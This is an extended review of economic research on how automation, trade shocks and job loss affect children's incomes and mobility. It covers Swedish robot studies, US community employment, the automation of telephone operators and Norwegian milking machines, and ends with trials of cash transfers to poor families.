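The firm-level check is more persuasive because it compares employers within the same industry. Swedish trade records list which firms imported robots in 1997. Among parents in exposed occupations, the slope was 0.081 steeper at firms that imported robots. Controlling for everything that workers at a firm had in common, such as good management, reduced the difference to 0.070. With a broader list of automation equipment, including conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools, the corresponding differences were 0.030 and 0.027, close to the industry result. Parents in less exposed occupations again showed no effect.

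However, import records miss many robot purchases, because many firms could buy from ABB, which builds robots in Västerås, Sweden, and smaller purchases from other EU countries went unrecorded. The check also had to leave out the matching and use only parents who were with the same employer in 1990 and 1997, which excludes anyone automation had already pushed out.

Heyman and Olsson tried an instrument here too, whether the firm's chief executive had a civil engineering degree, reasoning that engineers are quicker to adopt machines. It barely predicted robot imports, so those estimates are uninformative. It did better for the broader list and gave larger effects, but engineers may also run companies differently in other ways that affect workers.

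The recession is the most obvious rival explanation, because the industries that shed workers in 1992 might well be the ones that bought robots in 1996. Swedish GDP fell for three years running, and unemployment rose from just under 4% in 1991 to nearly 11% in 1994. Grenet and colleagues report that almost 500,000 jobs disappeared, about 60% of them in manufacturing and construction. Nybom and Stuhler (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in a recession*, found that the recession lowered income mobility in the municipalities it hit hardest.

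To test whether the recession had produced the result, Heyman and Olsson separated parents who had been unemployed between 1991 and 1994 from those who had not. If it had, the effect of robots should have been larger for the unemployed group. Among parents in exposed occupations, robots raised the slope by 0.023 for those who had been unemployed and 0.039 for those who had not, and the difference could be due to chance. This makes the recession a less likely cause but does not rule it out, because people can suffer from a recession without drawing unemployment benefit. Nybom reports in *The Long Arm of Recessions* that workers in the worst-affected parts of Sweden had lower earnings and employment for up to 25 years.

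Even with well-matched parents, the main comparison covers only 19 industries, so anything else that happened to the industries that bought robots could look like an effect of robots. The foreign instrument protects against problems specific to Sweden, but not against those an industry shared across Europe. If car makers everywhere faced tougher competition and responded by automating, the estimated harm from robots would include harm from competition. The firm-level results reduce this concern because they compare firms in the same industry.

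Comparing the older and younger children would also show whether grades fell because of the robots or because these families were already struggling. Swedes usually finish high school at about 19, so a child who was 15 in 1990 had left by 1994, before the robots in this study arrived, while one who was 7 was still in school in 2002. If robots lowered grades, they should have done so mainly for the younger children. Hilger made a similar comparison of American children by their age when their father was laid off.

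When Heyman and Olsson compared 284 municipalities instead of families, they found no detectable relation between the predicted number of new robots and the local rank–rank slope. They argue that a local average mixes families who lost with families who gained. Some children of workers in high-robot industries did better at school, which supports this, as does German research in which computer-controlled machine tools improved the prospects of children from low-income families. American researchers who compared local areas did find less upward mobility where robots spread, so Swedish schools and benefits, which are much the same across the country, may also help explain why no effect appeared in Sweden.

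## American communities where work disappeared

Most studies of job loss compare children whose parents lost work with children whose parents kept it. If job losses in a community also harm the second group, these comparisons understate the damage, especially when both groups live in the same place, as they did in the Norwegian study of children's ages. Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues (2024) found signs in *Changing Opportunity* that the understatement is large. Across the United States, children's adult incomes rose and fell with the employment rate of the other parents in their community, even when their own parents had jobs.

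### Two gaps that moved in opposite directions

The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, covers 57 million children born between 1978 and 1992. The researchers used tax and census records to rank parents by their average household income when the child was 13 to 17, and children by their own household income at 27. The table shows the children's average ranks.

| Children | Born 1978 | Born 1992 |
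|---|---|---|
| White, parents at the 75th percentile | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| White, parents at the 25th percentile | 48.4 | 46.1 |
| Black, parents at the 25th percentile | 33.5 | 35.1 |

The gap between white children from high-income and low-income families grew by 28%, from 11.1 places to 14.1. In 2023 dollars, it grew by about 18%, from $17,720 to $20,950 a year. Meanwhile, the gap between white and Black children from low-income families shrank by 27%. In dollars, it fell from $20,810 to $14,910 a year.

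Black and white children born into poverty became more alike in how likely they were to stay poor. Among children born in 1978 to parents in the bottom fifth of incomes, Black children were 14.7 percentage points more likely than white children to stay in the bottom fifth. For those born in 1992, the difference was 4.1 points. About half of this change came from Black children leaving poverty more often, and half from white children leaving it less often. The chance of rising from the bottom fifth to the top fifth changed much less for both groups.

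Among children born to low-income parents in 1992, Black children in the counties with the best prospects for Black children still did worse than white children in the counties with the worst prospects for white children.

These opposite trends may be one reason most studies of American mobility found no change. When researchers pool all children, the gains of Black children offset part of the losses of poor white children. The trends also began before the children looked for work. The gap in college admission test scores between high-income and low-income white children grew by 62% between those born in 1980 and those born in 1997.

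### Parents in the same community

Changes within families explain very little of these trends. Adjusting for parents' education, wealth, occupation and marital status reduced the growth in the gap between high-income and low-income white children by only 7%. With the same adjustment, the gap between Black and white children shrank slightly more. Differences between neighbourhoods explain no more, since the same trends appeared among children who grew up in the same census tract, an area of a few thousand people.

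Whatever changed must therefore have affected groups within the same neighbourhood differently. Chetty and colleagues defined a child's community as the families of the same race and similar income in the same county, and measured the share of parents in it who had jobs. For each percentage point that parental employment rose between the 1978 and 1992 birth years, the children's average rank rose by about 0.38 of a place. This relationship was the same in low-income white, low-income Black and high-income white communities.

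Changes in parents' employment account for most of the two national trends. The employment gap between high-income and low-income white parents widened by 7.7 points. At 0.38 places per point, that accounts for 2.9 places, almost the whole 3-place rise in the gap between their children. Employment among low-income Black parents improved by 6.4 points relative to low-income white parents, which accounts for 2.4 places, or about 60% of the narrowing between their children.

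The researchers measured parents' employment when the children were 27, even though most had left home. They did so because their wage records begin only in 2005, when the oldest children reached that age. They argue that parents who had stopped working by then often lived in places where work had been getting scarcer for years. Census data support this, since children's incomes were related in much the same way to adult employment in their county during their childhood.

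### Wilson's explanation

The sociologist William Julius Wilson had proposed a similar link decades earlier in *When Work Disappears* (1996), based on research among Black families on Chicago's South Side. He argued that crime, family break-up and reliance on welfare were "fundamentally a consequence of the disappearance of work". He thought joblessness did more harm to a neighbourhood than poverty did. A poor area where most adults have jobs still has daily routines, working role models and people who hear about vacancies. Where few adults work, even children with employed parents lose all three.

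Wilson also argued that the loss of factory jobs left fewer men with steady pay, so fewer couples married and more children grew up with one parent. He based this on observation, so it is hard to tell whether joblessness caused the other problems or followed from them. Chetty and colleagues tested part of his argument with data and found the relationship as strong among low-income white families as among the Black families he wrote about.

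### Children who moved early and late

Children may do better where more parents work because growing up there helps them. A weak local economy could also hurt parents first and their children later, when the children start work in the same place. Or the kinds of families living in the county could have changed. To separate these explanations, the researchers followed children who moved between counties exactly once before age 18.

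Children gained more from moving to a county where parental employment was rising if they moved when they were young. Among children born in 1992, those who moved before they were 8 ranked 0.26 of a place higher for each point by which parental employment had risen in the new county, compared with 0.04 for those who moved between 13 and 17. The local job market cannot be the whole explanation, because a child who arrives at 3 and one who arrives at 16 face the same job market as adults. The younger child, however, spends far more of childhood there. Children born around 1978 gained little from moving early to the same counties, as expected, because employment there had not yet risen.

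The gain shrank steadily with each year of age at the move, with no sudden drop at the start of high school, for example. In simplified form, the researchers' estimate is:

child's gain in rank = 0.339 × rise in parental employment × share of childhood spent in the county

If employment among parents like the child's own rose by 10 points, a child who arrived at birth would rank about 3.4 places higher at 27, and one who arrived at 9 would rank about 1.7 places higher. Each place was worth roughly $1,500 a year in these data, so the gain for a child who arrived at birth is about $5,000 a year. That gain, 0.339 places per point of employment, is about 90% of the 0.38 in the simple comparison, which implies that the childhood environment accounts for nearly all of the link.

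Families who move to improving counties probably differ from other families, and the method allows for that. But its estimates would be biased if the difference depended on the child's age, for example if ambitious parents sought out improving counties when their children were small but not when they were teenagers. The researchers tested for this by comparing siblings. When a family moved to a county where employment was rising, the younger child did better than the older one, and the gap was larger when the siblings were further apart in age. These comparisons gave an estimate of about 0.3.

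Siblings have the same parents but may not benefit equally from their parents' luck. If a mother found a better job when the family moved, her younger child would benefit from the extra pay for longer. However, adjusting for the change in parents' income after the move barely altered the main estimate, so higher pay is unlikely to explain much of it.

The estimates also hardly changed when the researchers limited the analysis to children whose parents had jobs. This is the most direct evidence that job losses can harm children even when their families seem unaffected. It is not quite proof, because the researchers counted parents as employed if they had any wages in the year the child turned 27. Some of these parents may have lost a job ten years earlier, or moved to a worse one.

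### The parents of classmates

Higher employment could help children because a county with more taxpayers can spend more on its schools, or it could help them through the people they know. To tell these apart, Chetty and colleagues compared children in adjacent school years, who share schools and budgets but have different friends. Facebook data on 1.6 million people born in 1993 showed that most childhood friendships are between people of nearly the same age.

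Children's incomes depended mainly on employment among the parents of children born in the same year. Employment among the parents of children a year older or younger mattered much less, and the relationship weakened as the age difference grew, much as friendships did. School funding probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it is unlikely to change so sharply from one birth year to the next.

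This test uses group averages, and a child's own parents are part of the average for the child's own year but not for the years on either side. Some of the jump at the child's own year may therefore be the ordinary effect of having a working parent.

White children from low-income families did better where more low-income white parents worked, but the employment of low-income Black parents in the same county made no difference. White parents' employment had more than fourteen times the effect of Black parents' employment on these children. If all parents mattered equally, it would have had about four times the effect, because low-income white residents outnumber low-income Black residents by about four to one in the average white child's county. For Black children, Black parents' employment had nearly four times the effect of white parents' employment, though the low-income Black and white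 populations were of similar size in the average Black child's county.

Segregated schools could produce the same pattern, because a fall in Black parents' employment might mostly damage the schools Black children attend. To test this, the researchers compared counties where Black children had similar numbers of white neighbours and schoolmates but which had different rates of marriage between Black and white people. Where such marriages were common, each extra point of employment among low-income white parents went with a gain of 0.23 of a place for low-income Black children, compared with about zero where they were rare. The researchers call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because counties with more intermarriage may also have other things that help Black children.

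I find social contact convincing as part of the explanation. The tests show that something other than a shared budget must also contribute, but they don't show that money is unimportant. Parents who lose work have less to spend on their children, and a county that loses employers has less to spend on its schools.

### What employment may stand for

Parental employment may merely track something else that changed at the same time, such as drug use, school quality or family structure. Chetty and colleagues use employment as a convenient summary of conditions among the parents in a community, and say their results do not show that employment itself is the cause. Parents' marriage rates and death rates also predicted how the children did.

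They make a narrower claim, that whatever factor employment is a proxy for affects children as they grow up, in proportion to the years they spend in the community. The comparison of early and late movers supports that claim even if the underlying cause is unknown.

If an opioid epidemic stopped parents from working and separately harmed their children, a new factory might raise employment without doing much for the children. *Changing Opportunity* (2024), a study summary by Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group at Harvard, suggests mentoring and job training for young people in places that lose work, and more contact between children from different backgrounds. It adds that the study does not identify specific measures that work.

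The study also does not establish why employment changed. The researchers suggest that the decline of manufacturing, outsourcing and the opioid epidemic may have reduced employment among less-educated workers, and that less discrimination, fewer people in prison and welfare reform may have helped Black employment hold up better. Other economists have studied particular shocks, mostly to factory work, by comparing more and less affected places.

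### Robots and middle-skill jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that, in American local labour markets, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Areas that later received the most robots had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, which makes it less likely that an earlier decline explains these losses.

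Berger and Engzell (2022), in *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States*, compared 722 local labour markets and found that children had significantly less upward mobility where robots had spread further. They attribute this effect to the places where people grew up, and it was clearest for boys from low-income homes.

Employment alone probably can't explain that result. If one robot per thousand workers lowers a community's employment by 0.2 points, and each point of employment moves a child who spends a whole childhood there up 0.34 of a place, the child loses about 0.07 of a place. With five robots per thousand workers, the loss would still be only a third of a place. It would be larger if mostly low-income parents lost jobs, as seems likely, and lower wages would add to it. The calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two quite different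 studies.

American towns depend more on their own taxes than Swedish ones do, which may be why Heyman and Olsson found no link between robots and mobility among Swedish municipalities.

Since 1980, machines and software have replaced many middle-skill jobs, which once paid decent wages to people without much education, and many of those workers have moved into low-paid services. In *Hollowing Out of Opportunity* (2022), Guo compared areas by how easily technology could replace their jobs and found that automation reduced upward mobility for children from poor and middle-class families and made them more likely to fall in the income ranking.

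The size of the effect is unclear. Guo reports that children in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure were "1.24% less likely" to rise from the bottom fifth to the top fifth than those in an area at the 25th percentile. The national average chance is 7.5%, so taken literally this is a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points, a negligible change. If Guo means 1.24 percentage points, the chance falls by about a sixth, similar to the one-seventh that Heyman and Olsson found in Sweden for children of exposed parents.

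Guo thinks the loss of middle-skill jobs could also explain why relative mobility in the US has stayed level while inequality has grown. Chetty and colleagues attribute the apparent stability partly to opposite trends among Black and white children. The two explanations are compatible, though there is more direct evidence for the second.

### Chinese imports and child poverty

Chinese factories began to compete with American ones on a large scale in the early 1990s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) took the title of *When Work Disappears* from Wilson and tested his argument nationwide. They compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2014 by how much imports from China grew in the industries that had employed each area's workers in 1990.

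They used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument, to exclude imports that rose only because Americans were buying more. They also checked the 1980s, before the competition arrived, and found no similar job losses in the areas that would later face it.

The table shows the effect of a one-point rise in Chinese imports' share of the market, about the average area's increase over a decade. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published margins of error.

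| Outcome | Level in 1990 | Effect, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–39 with a manufacturing job | 13.0% | −1.1 | −1.4 to −0.7 |
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | 53.1% | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.4 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | 24.0% | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.1 |
| Children living with a single parent who has no partner | 16.8% | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Children in households below the poverty line | 18.0% | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |

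Over the whole period, the average area's exposure rose by about 2.6 points, which would have added about 1.6 points to child poverty, or nearly a tenth of its 1990 level. The study did not follow the children into adulthood, so it does not measure how many stayed poor.

When import competition hit industries that mostly employed men, a one-point rise in imports increased child poverty by 2.1 points. For industries that mostly employed women, the estimate was a 1.1-point fall, which could be due to chance. Among people aged 18 to 25, men who lost out on factory work tended to be neither working nor studying, while women mostly enrolled in school. Drug and alcohol deaths also rose more among young men than among young women.

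Autor and colleagues see this as support for Wilson's account of marriage. With fewer men in steady work, women married less, but births did not fall as much, so more mothers were single. The results also held among non-Hispanic whites, not only in the Black neighbourhoods Wilson described.

Changes in family structure explain only a small part of the extra child poverty. In 1990, 47% of children living with a parent without a partner were poor, compared with 9% of those living with married parents. At 1990 poverty rates, the shift between household types accounts for only about 0.1 points of the 0.6-point increase. Most of the rest must come from lower incomes within each household type, which would include married couples in which the father lost his job or took a pay cut.

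### Upward mobility and college

Colantone, Ottaviano and Takeda (2024), in *Trade and Intergenerational Income Mobility*, linked Chinese imports directly to children's adult incomes. They used a method similar to that of Autor and colleagues, with local mobility figures from Chetty's 2014 study for people born between 1980 and 1982. Among children whose parents were in the lower half of the income distribution, those from areas that faced more Chinese competition between 1991 and 2007 had lower income ranks by their early thirties. This held after they adjusted for each area's earlier inequality and a rough measure of its past mobility.

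Much of that competition came too late to affect these people's childhoods. They were about 10 in 1991 and about 26 in 2007, so some may have done badly because they started work in a depressed town, like the Canadians who graduated in a recession. The 38% who had moved elsewhere by 2012 are still counted under their home area, but the problem remains because most had stayed. Chetty and colleagues could separate the effect of growing up in a place from the effect of starting work there only because they compared children who arrived at different ages.

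College enrolment also fell in the areas that faced more Chinese competition. Colantone and colleagues suggest that towns that lose employers may collect less tax and spend less on their schools, which makes education there worth less. They also suggest that young people may move away for work instead of studying. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with Autor and colleagues' finding that young women responded to the loss of factory jobs by studying more.

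Fewer poor students go to college after statewide job losses. Ananat and her co-authors found that low tuition did not reduce this drop, so cost is probably not the main reason for it. Poor students may instead do worse at school when work disappears around them, or see less point in college.

Young people do not always react to local job losses as they do to a parent's layoff. Autor and colleagues cite another study by Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Gibson-Davis, which found that local job losses lowered teenage birth rates, and that teenagers had less sex and used more contraception. In Brazil, girls whose parents had been laid off became more likely to have a child. The countries differ in many ways, but local job losses may make teenagers more cautious, while a parent's layoff also brings trouble at home.

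### Where the factory explanation falls short

Chetty and colleagues found that the prospects of low-income white children fell most on the coasts and in the Great Plains. They fell less in the industrial Midwest and Appalachia, where children born in 1978 already had poor prospects. If the loss of factory jobs were the main reason for the national trends, industrial areas should have had the largest falls. Parts of the Midwest and Appalachia had been losing factory jobs since before the children in the study were born, so some of the harm may have come too early to show up as a change. But in San Francisco and much of New England, prospects fell from good to about the level of Ohio and Michigan, and robots are an unlikely reason.

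It is also hard to explain the difference between Charlotte and Atlanta by any national shock. Both are fast-growing southern cities with similar populations, and both had very low mobility for children born in 1978. Between the 1978 and 1992 birth cohorts, low-income Black children in Charlotte gained 3.7 places in the income ranking and caught up with the national average for that group, while those in Atlanta gained almost nothing.

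## Machines that took jobs while the next generation did well

Children mostly had worse prospects in American areas that lost factory work after 1990. In the 1920s and 1930s, a machine eliminated one of the most common jobs for young women in hundreds of American towns, but the next generation of young women was about as likely to have work as before. Some young people in Norway and Germany gained when machines changed the work around them. Much weaker evidence suggests something similar happened in China.

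### Telephone operators in the United States

In 1920, most callers in the United States still spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almost all operators were young, white, American-born women, and most worked for AT&T, then the country's largest employer. Because up to 40% of them left each year, many women held the job only briefly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

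Dial telephones made operators unnecessary for local calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved switches to complete the circuit. A smaller town usually changed to dialling in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. By 1940, 60% of AT&T's telephones had dials.

Feigenbaum and Gross dated these changes from AT&T's archives and local newspapers. They then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 towns and cities that had changed to dialling by 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not, none of which had more than 100,000 people in 1920. The comparison is fair only if AT&T did not install dials where young women's job prospects were already changing. Young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of towns beforehand. The best predictor of a change to dialling was by far a town's population, because manual exchanges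 became very expensive to run as they grew. Luck also played a part, as Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dials in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a town changed over. The table shows the effects on white American-born women, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The 95% ranges were calculated from the published margins of error.

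| Outcome | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0.0 (−1.1 to +1.1) | +0.1 (−0.8 to +1.0) |
| Of those with jobs: telephone operators | −1.9 (−2.3 to −1.5) | −1.2 (−1.3 to −1.0) |
| Of those with jobs: typists and secretaries | +0.5 (−0.1 to +1.1) | +0.6 (0.0 to +1.1) |
| Of those with jobs: restaurant workers | +1.2 (+0.7 to +1.7) | +0.4 (+0.1 to +0.8) |
| Typical pay in their occupations | −1.9% (−3.1 to −0.7) | −0.2% (−1.0 to +0.6) |

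Women in their early twenties often took office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less, so they lost a little income.

The employment result is less precise than it looks. The operator jobs lost to dialling equalled only about 0.7% of the number of young women in these towns, including those without jobs. The margin of error just allows for a fall in employment of that size, which would mean that nothing had replaced the lost jobs. The growth in other occupations makes this less likely. If the missing operators had spread across all other occupations in proportion to each one's size, secretarial work would have grown by about 0.2 points and restaurant work by less than 0.1, but both grew much more.

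Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations for the growth in other jobs. They found no sign in the 1940 census that women had to accept lower wages, though they could not have detected a change of under 10%. Young women also did not push other groups out of these occupations. Dialling did little for the wider economy, since telephone charges usually rose afterwards and businesses saved less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

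Their preferred explanation is that employers found new work for women who would otherwise have been operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have started hiring a stenographer to take notes on patients. Acemoglu and Restrepo had predicted this response, reasoning that firms have more incentive to create tasks for workers when automation makes workers easier to hire. The evidence is indirect, and restaurant work did not spread to new industries in the same way.

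New jobs did not always make up for the ones lost. After automation, young women did worse in towns that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, and in towns that the Great Depression hit hardest.

### The women already at the switchboard

Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Because the women's surnames changed when they married, the researchers traced them through family trees that relatives had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and with operators in towns that still had manual exchanges.

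Ten years later, women who had been telephone operators in towns that changed to dialling were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those in other towns. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the estimates for younger women were around 3 points and less certain. Operators who kept working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in other towns.

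A government survey from the time had similar results. Of 78 women who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less in their new jobs.

### Milking machines in Norway

Young women usually milked the cows by hand on Norwegian dairy farms until farms began buying milking machines after the Second World War. *Gender-biased technological change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, *American Economic Review*, January 2026) studies what became of these women by combining registers of the whole population with farm census figures for each municipality.

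The machines pushed young women out of farming in municipalities with a lot of dairy farming. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, these women moved to cities at higher rates than men and were more likely to get a degree there. They found better-paid work, many of them in skilled jobs in services and the public sector, which were both growing. By the end of the period studied, women had gained about 5 places in the income ranking relative to men.

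That figure compares women with men, so it would also rise if men had fallen behind. But the women got more schooling and better-paid jobs, so much of the rise was probably a real improvement for them.

Losing a job can raise a person's income only if something had kept them from taking a better one. *Gender-biased technological change* explains the gain this way, arguing that too many young women had been working on farms when their work was worth more elsewhere. Custom probably kept them there, and the machines removed their reason to stay. Something similar may explain why Swedish students who avoided their laid-off fathers' trades in the 1990s went on to earn more.

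### Computers in Germany

Technology can also change which workers employers value. In *Computers as Stepping Stones?* (2025), Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues studied the spread of computers through German workplaces in the 1990s. They found that workers whose parents had little education became more likely to enter the occupations that adopted computers, and that the pay gap between them and workers with better-educated parents shrank within those occupations. The change contributed significantly to a fall in the pay gap across all occupations, which neither a changing supply of skilled workers nor rising skill levels explained.

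Arntz and colleagues propose that computers raised the reward for skill relative to that for having the right parents. Suppose two equally skilled people each earn €2,000 a month for their skills, and one gets another €200 through family contacts, so the other earns about 9% less. If computers raise the pay for their skills to €2,400 and the contacts are still worth €200, the gap falls to about 8%.

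But this helps poorer families only if their children have the skills. Educated parents also tend to pass on more skill, so higher pay for skill can widen the gap between their children and those of less educated parents, on average. In Germany in the 1990s, the narrowing effect was evidently stronger than the widening one, but that may not hold for every technology or school system.

This is also a weaker case of machines taking jobs than the other two. Arntz and colleagues studied who entered occupations that used computers and what they earned there, so their pay results exclude anyone whom computers put out of work. They also grouped workers by their parents' education, not income.

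### Robots and routine work in China

Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, used national household survey data for 2014 to 2022. They measured exposure to automation in two ways and got opposite results.

Their measure of routine work scores each occupation by how repetitive its tasks are and how little analysis or dealing with people it involves. It uses American descriptions of occupations, adjusted for China's level of development. Workers whose jobs were one standard deviation more routine earned about 12% less than others of similar age and schooling in the same industry and province.

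The robot measure applies to whole provinces:

exposure = (sum over industries of industry's share of the province's jobs in 2015 × industry's weight) × (robot imports this year ÷ robot imports in 2015)

An industry's weight is its share of the earlier growth in robots. Workers in more exposed provinces earned more, about 17% for each unit of the index, though a unit has no simple meaning. Their jobs also had slightly higher status, but that difference could be due to chance once the researchers controlled for industry. The income gain was largest for people in analytical jobs and smaller for manual workers.

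These results do not show that robots raised incomes. The index uses the same national robot imports for every province, so it differs between provinces only because of the industries they had in 2015. Car manufacturing carries 97% of the weight, so the index is close to a measure of how many people in a province built cars. Provinces with more car workers may be richer for many other reasons. The link with income remained when the researchers left out the car industry, but it disappeared when they also compared each province with itself over time. That stricter test has little variation to work with, so it can't prove that robots had no effect. The index also leaves out robots made in China, which accounted for 57% of the domestic market by 2024.

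The robot results concern the workers themselves, not their children. For families, Niño Zarazúa and Wang looked at how routine the child's own job was, and estimated, in simplified form:

child's job status = constant + 0.022 × father's job status − 11.7 × routine work − 0.029 × (father's job status × routine work)

For children whose jobs are one standard deviation less routine than average, each extra point of the father's status is associated with an extra 0.051 of a point for the child. The association is roughly zero for those whose jobs are one standard deviation more routine than average. The researchers do not take this as a sign of equal opportunity, because people in routine jobs have low status whatever their fathers did.

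The estimate is weak evidence of what automation did to these children. Status and routine content are both scores attached to an occupation, so the figure of 11.7 largely compares two scores for the same job. A child's job also depends partly on family background, so it is a poor measure of an outside shock.

The income results are even less reliable. In the main sample, routine work was associated with a weaker link between parents' and children's incomes. When the researchers added survey data from 2010 and 2012, routine work was associated with a stronger link in the simplest comparison and made almost no difference once they accounted for industry. They had originally left those years out because the questionnaires differed. That may explain the change, but the conclusion should not depend on the income results.

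### What the good outcomes had in common

In the American and Norwegian cases, other employers were hiring for jobs that the displaced workers or their successors could do. Offices and restaurants took on the young women who would have been operators, and services and the public sector took on the former milkmaids. Both groups were women, and these kinds of work were growing quickly and increasingly open to them. American men who lost out on factory jobs after 1990 had no similar alternative, and many of those under 26 were neither working nor studying. In some towns, young women did worse after dialling arrived, which also suggests that whether new jobs follow a new machine depends on local employers and the health of the economy.

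The number and pace of job losses matter too. Telephone operating made up about 3% of young women's jobs in these towns, and the exchanges were automated one town at a time over several decades. Young workers would have a much harder time finding other work if generative AI removed first jobs from many occupations at once.

Cheap schooling helped in different ways. In Norway, where university is free, the women went back to education after losing farm work. In the United States, the switch to dial telephones had no measurable effect on school attendance. High school was already common and telephone companies preferred high-school graduates, so young women there could probably do office work without further study. Schooling seems to matter most when the new jobs demand more than the old ones.

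Philipp Ager said in a University of Mannheim (2024) press release that the milking-machine results show the importance of giving workers new skills. The results support education for people at the start of their careers, but they provide much less evidence about retraining a 45-year-old.

More schooling doesn't protect people's incomes if it still leads to routine work. In China, the same increase in routine work went with an income loss of 6.5% for people with six years of schooling and 16.4% for those with sixteen. Graduates in routine jobs still earned more than non-graduates in those jobs, but they got less benefit from their degrees.

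Young people also had more time to change direction. Operators over 25 lost far more than the younger women who never entered the trade. In China, the loss associated with routine work rose from about 3% at age 20 to over 20% at age 70, although older workers may differ from younger ones in other ways.

Norwegian women had to move to the cities for new jobs, while American women mostly found them in the same town. Moving helps less if it does not bring access to schools and services. China's household registration system, the hukou, restricts rural migrants' access to both in cities, and people with rural registration do much more routine work than those with urban registration.

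### Displaced workers and their children

The American and Norwegian results show that a generation did well, but not how the children of displaced workers did. Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women in the same towns before and after the change, regardless of who their parents were. If 2% of the children in a town had a mother who lost her job at the exchange, and those children later earned 9% less, as the children of displaced fathers did in Canada, their generation's average earnings would fall by about 0.2%. That is too little for a comparison of towns to detect.

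Few operators had children who could be affected by their job loss. In 1930, 12% of operators in the telephone industry were mothers, though the share was probably higher among the older women, who lost most. In Norway, the women who lost the work were the next generation of farming families, so their later success shows that young people can recover from losing a job to a machine, but not what would have happened to the children of a displaced 40-year-old.

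The Swedish robot study followed families and found small losses among the children of low-paid parents, though some other children gained. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the telephone operators, but it should be possible because the family trees Feigenbaum and Gross used to trace the women also record their children.

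## Cash payments to poor families

If children suffer because their parents lose income, giving poor parents money should help the children. Brazilian unemployment benefits kept some teenagers in school, but those payments went only to people who had just lost a job. Researchers in the United States have given low-income families unconditional cash for years at a time, choosing the families at random. The parents spent more on their children, but the children have shown no clear gains so far. Research on older American programmes has found benefits to children that last into adulthood.

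### A monthly payment from birth

In a trial called Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers in twelve maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St Paul between May 2018 and June 2019. All had household incomes below the federal poverty line in the previous year. A computer assigned 400 at random to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. The money arrived on a debit card, and mothers could spend it however they liked. The researchers promised 40 months of payments and later extended them to 76, so the last ones were due in 2025.

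The larger payment equalled 18% of the average mother's income at the start. Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth*, found that over the first three years the high-payment households spent more money on goods for the child and more time on early learning activities. The rest of the household budget changed little.

The children took tests at about age 4, by which time the high-payment families had received about $16,000. In *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) compared the groups on vocabulary, behaviour, brain activity, executive function (which includes the ability to switch between rules), visual puzzles, early reading skills and diagnoses such as autism or speech delay. None of the seven outcomes differed significantly between the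 groups. Of the six outcomes for which the researchers had predicted a direction, only two differed in that direction.

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gain of 0.1. In Norway, a parent's job loss lowered teenagers' grades by 0.1 standard deviations, and in Denmark the harm to infants was 0.04. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit from extra money as large as the harm from a layoff, though its estimates show no sign of one.

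Noble and colleagues consider several reasons for the result. Inflation cut the dollar's buying power by about 18% over the study. Government aid also grew during the pandemic. In 2021 these mothers were eligible for roughly $15,000 in tax credits and emergency payments, about double the year before, so another $333 a month may have made less difference. But the extra time and money that parents spent on their children hardly varied before, during and after the pandemic, which is evidence against the pandemic as an explanation.

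In the newest analysis, from September 2026, Laurel Raffington and her co-authors used chemical marks on the DNA in the children's saliva at age 4 to estimate how fast they were ageing. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Gave Cash to Low-Income Moms, And It Altered Their Babies' Aging*, reports that children in the high-payment group were ageing 0.17 standard deviations more slowly. Other DNA measures, including one associated with cognition, showed no clear benefit. According to DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, the mothers' ageing did not differ between the groups, and nobody yet knows whether the children's difference will last or affect their health.

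At age 1, children in the same trial's high-payment group had more fast brain activity, a pattern associated with better cognitive development later. That difference had disappeared by age 4, which is a reason for caution. A difference in one slower band of brain activity remained, but the researchers had not named it in advance as an outcome. Baby's First Years' *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) describes how the team will analyse the next tests, at ages 6 and 8.

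### A thousand dollars a month

If $333 a month was too little, a larger payment should work better. OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, ran a trial in which 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Their household incomes could be up to three times the poverty line, so many were better off than the mothers in Baby's First Years. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects on the more than 4,000 children in these households.

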